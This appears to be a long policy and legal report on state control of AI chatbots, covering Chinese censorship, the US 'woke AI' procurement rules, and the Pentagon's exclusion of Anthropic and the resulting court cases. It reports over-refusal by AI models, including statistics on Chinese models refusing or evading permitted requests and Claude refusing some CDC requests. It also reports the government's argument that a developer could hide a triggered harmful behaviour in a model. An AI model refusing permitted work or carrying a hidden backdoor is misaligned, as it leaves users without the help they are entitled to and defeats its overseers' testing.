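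The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people (59.7%) more often than requests to express an opinion (32.6%). They even refused to help organise support for the government (53.7%) more often than to help criticise it (41.7%). Earlier research found the same priority among Chinese social media censors, who often left criticism up but removed posts that could bring people together. Still, 41.7% is a high refusal rate for plain criticism. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to classify the requests rather than fulfil them. Three models completed this task, and they correctly classified such criticism as involving no organising 95.2% of the time. These models could make the distinction but refused anyway, which is what we would expect if developers restrict more than they must.

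Counting only refusals can miss much of the control, because models also evade questions. In Chinese, 23% of the models' answers to political requests were evasions, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. But someone who rarely asks about Chinese politics may hardly notice any restriction. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked models across a wide range of social issues from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, with refusals heavily concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics.

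Some of this control may reach people outside China. A restriction trained into a model's weights comes with every downloaded copy, unlike a filter on the developer's servers. A government can also influence models it cannot regulate. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers found two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. State media in the training data could produce that slant without any licensing requirement.

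### Conditions on what the US government buys

The U.S. government has no comparable test for models that the public uses, but it sets political conditions on the models it buys. President Trump introduced them in a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies may buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that satisfy two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids slanting answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

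The order cites real failures, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against ideology that makes answers less accurate. An agency that uses a model to answer the public has good reason to want its history right. The order also commits the government to being "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But when Trump signed it, he urged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

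*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how federal agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask about filters, bias tests, standing instructions that steer the model's answers, and changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. OMB set no official questions or passing scores. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and it expressly does not govern regulation of AI outside federal agencies.

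Critics doubted that anyone could apply the neutrality rule fairly. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* cited a Stanford paper that called true political neutrality in AI impossible, and reported that other experts saw the order as a way to control information. Brookings, a think tank, contrasted the order with President Biden's emphasis on preventing discrimination by AI. Hickok (2026) found OMB's memo too lax, arguing that it let vendors evaluate themselves and did too little about existing contracts.

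As at the IRS, the vague wording lets officials choose their targets, because every model gives some answers that somebody considers slanted. DEI is the only dogma that the order names. OMB left out the mention of DEI when it restated the principle. That omission makes the rule more even-handed on paper, but it lets the next administration decide what counts as dogma.

Later contract terms kept some of this discretion. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for many agencies, proposed neutrality duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*. It removed most of the "unbiased AI" wording after public comments, but the final clause, mandatory from 19 October, still reserves the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions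 clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and feared officials could label any content ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the reduced version to do much less harm than the draft.

The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output.

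American constitutional law treats government purchases differently from rules for the public. A government may generally choose what it pays for, and a company that loses a contract can still sell to everyone else. But in a 2013 case about AIDS funding, the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt its views on prostitution to receive the money, because that controlled their speech outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably ask for a neutral model for its own staff, but would have a weak legal case for making the contract depend on the output of the developer's public chatbot. A developer might still change the public version to avoid maintaining two, though it could leave that version alone and give the government's copy separate instructions.

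### Official questions about chatbots' answers

Officials can also put pressure on chatbot developers by asking for documents. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether officials had pressed them to build censorship into AI. Congress would have had good reason to expose any such pressure. Jordan did not write to xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, was advising Trump at the time, though the omission proves little by itself.

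Four months later, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft received a demand even though its chatbot, Copilot, had declined to rank them. Bailey used the state's consumer protection law, on the theory that a biased chatbot deceives its customers.

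Consumer protection law is a sensible tool against a company that advertises a neutral product and secretly rigs it. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, and a court would probably protect it. The companies still have to pay lawyers and search their files. They can avoid the next such letter by training their models not to compare politicians, which would cost them very little and require no order from Bailey or a judge.

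### Would a licence allow censorship?

By May 2026 the Trump administration was considering government review of new models before release. Critics warned that the administration would use any licensing system to block models it considered "woke", or to demand other favours from developers. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called some of this worry warranted and compared the danger to the FCC under its chairman, Brendan Carr. In September 2025 Carr publicly threatened broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel's show off the air for several days.

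Trump's June order on voluntary review expressly disclaimed licensing, according to McDermott's law firm analysis, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Congress would have to pass a law to turn voluntary review into a general licence, because an executive order cannot by itself require private developers to get permission. A president might try to stretch an older statute, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that Act has an exception for informational materials, which federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether the exception covers an AI model is an open question.

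The new law would also have to let the agency consider political content, either openly or through a vague term. The FRONTIER Act's test of imminent catastrophic risk would be hard to apply to a chatbot's opinion of the president. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, which would have scored applicants partly on their reputation, left much more room for considering political content. Finally, the agency would have to refuse a particular model and defend that refusal in court.

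American law gives political speech some of its strongest protections, and an American copy of China's list of forbidden political content would almost certainly fail in court. Since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), courts have presumed that official bans on speech before publication are unconstitutional. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, which is close to what critics fear for AI. The Supreme Court required such a censor to go to court quickly and prove its case, rather than leaving the exhibitor to sue. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that a government may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance.

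First Amendment protection for chatbot output is uncertain, partly because courts have not settled whether it is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI. Developers can argue that they choose how a model answers much as an editor chooses articles, and users can claim a right to receive information, but neither argument is certain to win.

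The agency could also give a reason that has nothing to do with speech. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although the app had some 170 million American users. Lawmakers had worried about both what TikTok showed people and the data it collected, but the Court found the concern about data sufficient. An agency that disliked a model's politics could likewise cite the model's hacking ability, and a judge might well defer to the agency. The developer would have to prove the real motive, under the tests for retaliation that courts also apply to government contracts.

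Informal pressure is harder still to challenge. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce companies into punishing someone else's speech. The official in that case had run New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's AI office. The NRA could cite meetings and letters as evidence. But a developer waiting for a licence may soften its model's answers about the president without anyone asking it to, leaving no threat to show a judge. Researchers could look for the change with the method Liu and colleagues used, by asking a model the same questions about politicians of both parties before and after the government reviews it.

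## Did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic for security reasons or as punishment?

In social media posts on 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut Anthropic off from government work and accused it of endangering American troops. Most companies that suspect retaliation have no such threats to show a judge. In August a federal judge in California ruled that Trump and Hegseth had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, but in September an appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon could lawfully exclude the company over a contract dispute.

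### From a contract dispute to a ban

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

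In autumn 2025, officials told Anthropic that it would have to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Over three months of emails, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

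According to Judge Rita Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon held that it, and not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand did not apply to Anthropic alone.

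Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news reports quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two men met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

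Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump wrote that he would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how the military fights. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company, in a post, of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

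The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated Monday 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of them, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

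### Two statutes and two courts

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress sends challenges under the two statutes to different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers only the Pentagon, and a company contests its use in a federal trial court. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to purchasing across the government. Challenges under § 4713 go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

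| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Less intrusive measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
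| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not require it | Required, except when an urgent national security interest calls for immediate action |
| Who decided Anthropic's case | Judge Lin, for Anthropic | D.C. Circuit, 2–1 for the Pentagon |

Suppose a company sells the army navigation software and states in the contract that the software will not guide vehicles near hospitals. Nobody would normally call this company an adversary, and a limit disclosed in the contract hardly subverts a system. But the company has controlled how its product operates, so if "manipulate" just means "control", it falls under § 4713 however honest or well-meaning it is.

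This difference in wording explains how Anthropic could win under one statute and lose under the other. The Pentagon relied on it after Judge Lin's August ruling, when it told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were distinct actions under different statutes, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. But both courts also had to decide whether officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The statutes cannot explain why the courts disagreed about that, because the same First Amendment applies in both.

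### The test for retaliation

A company that claims retaliation must prove that it engaged in speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects, that the government then did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the government's decision. If the company proves all three, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate. Proving that it could lawfully have done so isn't enough.

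The last step matters most when a company has both criticised the government and given it a legitimate reason to act. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Vullo*, the National Rifle Association case. Maria Vullo, the New York regulator, had investigated insurance policies that the group endorsed, some of which broke state law. According to the group's complaint, she also offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it cut its ties with the group. The Court held that, if this was true, the illegal policies did not excuse her. It also rejected her argument that she had regulated business relationships rather than speech.

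Under the balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh the value of a government employee's or contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its operations well. An agency may, for example, end a consultant's contract if his public attacks on its staff make it impossible for them to work together, but a regulator could not fine a member of the public for the same remarks.

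### Judge Lin's findings

On 26 March Judge Lin, a Biden appointee, temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. She found the designation "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The Pentagon's lawyers had argued that Anthropic was designated because it had tried to limit military use of its models, which made it untrustworthy, and not because it had disagreed openly. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier.

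In the final ruling of 27 August, Judge Lin found that Anthropic had met all three parts of the retaliation test. Amodei had spoken on a matter of great public importance, and she cited *Vullo* against the government's argument that contract negotiations involve no protected speech. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others. As evidence of motive, she cited officials' own words, including a memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had "escalated" during the negotiations, partly because it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

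The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term privately. Judge Lin answered that Anthropic had imposed the same restrictions for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared it for classified work and praised Claude. The record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. She also noted that the government had said in a filing that it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed that fear by accepting the term.

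These points weaken the government's explanation without ruling it out. The dispute became public at about the time the negotiations were breaking down, so the timing fits a reaction to either the publicity or the breakdown. Officials may also have taken the refusal as evidence about the company's character and come to fear sabotage because of it, even if a signature would not have completely reassured them. No other supplier had refused the term quietly, so there is no similar case to compare with Anthropic's.

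The technical evidence did more damage to the government's case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot see, alter or switch off a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. To change anything, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government did not contest this and stopped relying on Michael's warning.

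The government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of its model by hiding a harmful behaviour in it. Testing cannot completely rule this out, because testers might never try the one input that triggers the behaviour. But the same is true of every company's models, and the government agreed that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than other developers'. In Judge Lin's reading, the difference was that officials had stopped trusting Anthropic after it criticised them.

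She found several other signs that the officials had decided the outcome in advance. Regulations require a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. Hegseth sent six congressional committees identical letters stating that no less intrusive measure was available, but the letters didn't discuss any alternatives. At the meeting on 24 February he had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that the company would sabotage it. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

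For these reasons she ruled that the § 3252 designation was arbitrary as well as retaliatory. She also found that it did not fit the statute, which she read as covering covert acts or hacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. And she found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them before acting. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies on some or all claims because they had taken no part in the ban or had taken only interim steps.

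### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

The government's case starts from a principle Anthropic never disputed, that a buyer can refuse a product that might not do what the buyer needs. A commander who relies on Claude to sort intelligence during a battle must know that it will answer. A model trained to avoid mass surveillance might also refuse a lawful search for one American hostage. Nobody can predict every such refusal by examining the model's weights, and the commander may not discover one until lives depend on the answer.

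Officials had some reasons to worry about this. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use, and the government identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop it.

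Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case proceeded. On 8 April the three judges, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson, refused without deciding who was right. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They accepted that some of the harm to Anthropic would be permanent, because the government would not have to pay damages for lost business if the company later won. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

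On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. Katsas found "ample support" for Hegseth's decision, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic, by its own account, "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might do so again to block work that the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract.

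Katsas focused on how Anthropic trains Claude, whereas Judge Lin had focused on Anthropic's terms of use. She found that the two disputed restrictions on the Pentagon were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. But Anthropic also trains its models to behave in certain ways, and some of that training shapes the government version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government had dropped its claim about post-deployment tampering. The court also relied on Claude's earlier refusals. Katsas considered the training itself to be "manipulating" a product already. In his reading, the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and he had no reason to doubt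 the company's "noble intentions".

The National Law Review describes how the majority disposed of Anthropic's other arguments:

- Less intrusive measures. Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of every system that used Claude. An ordinary contract termination for the same security reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much, and investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion after the exclusion.
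- Notice. The government had a legitimate need to act quickly, so it could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards.
- Speech. The Pentagon removed Anthropic because it refused a contract term. It had not retaliated during the company's years of advocacy, and it kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

The finding on speech sensibly distinguishes between refusing a term and arguing against it in public. A school that needs a caterer to cook meat can drop one who refuses, even if he refuses on principle and explains why in the newspaper, but it may not drop one who cooks the meat as agreed and writes articles against eating it. Anthropic had both refused a term and argued its case in public, and the majority concluded that the Pentagon stopped doing business with it only because of the refusal.

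But the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the distinction itself. Some of Anthropic's years of advocacy took place under the previous administration, and Hegseth had been in office for only 13 months. Officials who tolerate general essays about AI safety may still punish a company that publicly defies them. The continued negotiations prove little either way, though Judge Lin thought they showed officials pursuing a deal and a public punishment at the same time, since officials who believed the company was a saboteur would hardly have wanted a contract with it.

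The ruling on notice is also open to question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Claude could stay in use for up to six months, and that Anthropic argued it was contradictory to order it to keep supplying a product supposedly too dangerous for others to use. An army may need months to safely replace a product it depends on, even if the risk is urgent, but the Pentagon could easily have spent a few days of that time hearing Anthropic's reply. In August the D.C. Circuit itself had ruled that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a company it had labelled a "Chinese military company", before putting it on a public list. The court would not presume then that a hearing would have made no difference, yet the majority in Anthropic's case concluded that one would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

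Henderson objected to the majority's reading of "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that "otherwise manipulate" must therefore mean something similarly subversive or deceptive. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software provider, which could be a supply-chain risk under that reading because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

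### How far judges should defer

Judges have good reasons to defer to the Pentagon on whether a product is dangerous. They rarely know what the military knows, and soldiers may die if a judge wrongly keeps an unreliable product in use. Judge Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, but even with the greatest possible deference, she found no specific reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage.

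A judge can accept Hegseth's prediction that Claude might fail in a battle and still ask whether he acted because of it, since knowing more about weapons doesn't make officials more credible about their own motives. If judges couldn't ask this, officials could punish any critic by naming a plausible danger. Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

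Courts sometimes excuse hostile language when a decision has an independent justification. In another case in 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Lin, upheld a Trump order that federal employees' unions had called retaliatory. The hostile remarks appeared in talking points accompanying the order, and the judges found that Trump would have issued it anyway. Judge Lin found that case different because Trump and Hegseth had put their attacks on Anthropic in the announcements themselves.

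Anthropic's critics think the judge gave military needs too little weight. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He agrees with the judge that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but argues that she overlooked the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product that a mission depends on.

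### Where refusing to buy becomes punishment

The Pentagon could have gotten most of what a dissatisfied buyer needs by ending its own contracts with Anthropic. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasted these ordinary procurement channels with the rarely used statute that the Pentagon chose. But Claude could still have reached the Pentagon inside other companies' products. A buyer that distrusts a part can reasonably tell its suppliers to leave it out of the products it buys, and the § 4713 exclusion does roughly this. The possibility of Claude arriving through suppliers is a real reason for the exclusion, though Michael's memo did not give it.

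Trump's order also applied to civilian agencies that had no role in warfare, and one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A fear that Claude might fail in battle doesn't justify removing it from the FDA's work, though a president might want the whole executive branch to avoid a supplier he distrusts. The government offered Judge Lin no evidence that national security required such a broad ban.

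Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had even less to do with what the Pentagon bought. It would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department, even though the Pentagon would never have received anything Claude produced. As in *Vullo*, an official was pressing third parties to cut ties with a critic. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised this. But it never withdrew the order, and Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by refusing future contracts to companies that ignored it.

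By that point Anthropic had already begun to lose business. Over a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with worries about the ban, and by its own estimate the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even the prospect of such a loss can deter other critics if courts act slowly. Anthropic waited 27 days for an injunction in California and never got one in Washington.

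Even the narrower exclusion can reach further than the Pentagon needs. It bars contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, and the National Law Review asks whether that would include a human resources tool serving staff who work on one. Some companies may drop Anthropic altogether because they can't be sure which uses are barred, which would partly restore Hegseth's boycott without an order.

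Hegseth may have meant the designation mainly as leverage to make Anthropic sign, a motive that neither "security" nor "punishment for speech" describes well. He threatened it on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term. Using the designation as leverage would misuse a power that Congress created against sabotage, but it would not be retaliation in the legal sense unless Anthropic's speech also drove the decision.

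On the evidence so far, the Pentagon had a legitimate reason to stop relying on Claude, but its officials then imposed penalties that this reason cannot explain. They insulted the company when announcing the measures and looked for reasons afterwards, which suggests that at least the two broadest measures were punishment. The motive for the § 4713 exclusion is harder to judge. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the designation that Judge Lin found retaliatory, so the two probably had similar motives. But it is the measure the Pentagon would most plausibly have taken against a supplier that had refused without speaking publicly.

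### The request for a rehearing

Both rulings remain in force. Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the government-wide ban, Hegseth's boycott and the § 3252 designation, while the § 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the department. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the California case. That can be true of her reading of § 3252, but it is hard to see how it applies to her findings on motive.

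On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively" covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice rules, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

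A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In November a Trump-aligned think tank opposed a rehearing and cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance for the full court to settle (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet ruled on the petition.

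## How did voluntary review of AI models turn into an order to cut off access?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. The department used export law for the ban rather than the voluntary scheme, which officials were still designing.

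### The order of 2 June

Trump had rejected a more ambitious draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The version he signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified, so outsiders can't work out which models qualify, but a developer can ask whether its own model does.

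A developer whose model qualifies can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If both stages took 30 days, the public would get the model two months after the government did.

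Nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the review scheme as the legal basis for a licence, but a later clause preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws. Another clause denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under it if the government kept a model for 45 days.

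*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the scheme voluntary in form but said it built "significant institutional architecture". Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for cyber defence.

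The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. It told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern.

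As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer in Ohio with an American credit card might be a Canadian student. Rather than risk breaking the order each time it served such a customer, the company turned the models off for everyone.

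The government has not published its legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, worked out the most likely one three days later in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as physical goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

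The letter that ended the ban supports this reading. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, "including deemed export", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Whether export law really reaches this far depends on what the government was controlling:

- The model's weights are technology in the ordinary sense. But customers who use a model online never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff.
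- Some of the model's answers might count as technology too, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
- Access to the running model is the weakest basis. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The House would hardly have needed that bill if the law already covered such use.

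Anthropic complied under protest and the government lifted the controls within three weeks, which left these questions open. A court might not have settled them quickly anyway, since the 2018 export statute rules out most ordinary judicial review.

The ban also affected people whose support the government had reason to want. Rozenshtein noted that restricting foreign employees could keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week after a presidential memorandum told American security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system they depended on, Washington cut its allies off from one they depended on. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move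 "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China.

Dated letters and announcements show that the controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and that Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June. Press accounts were less exact. Fortune reported that the ban lasted two weeks (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), while Deutsche Welle reported about three (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

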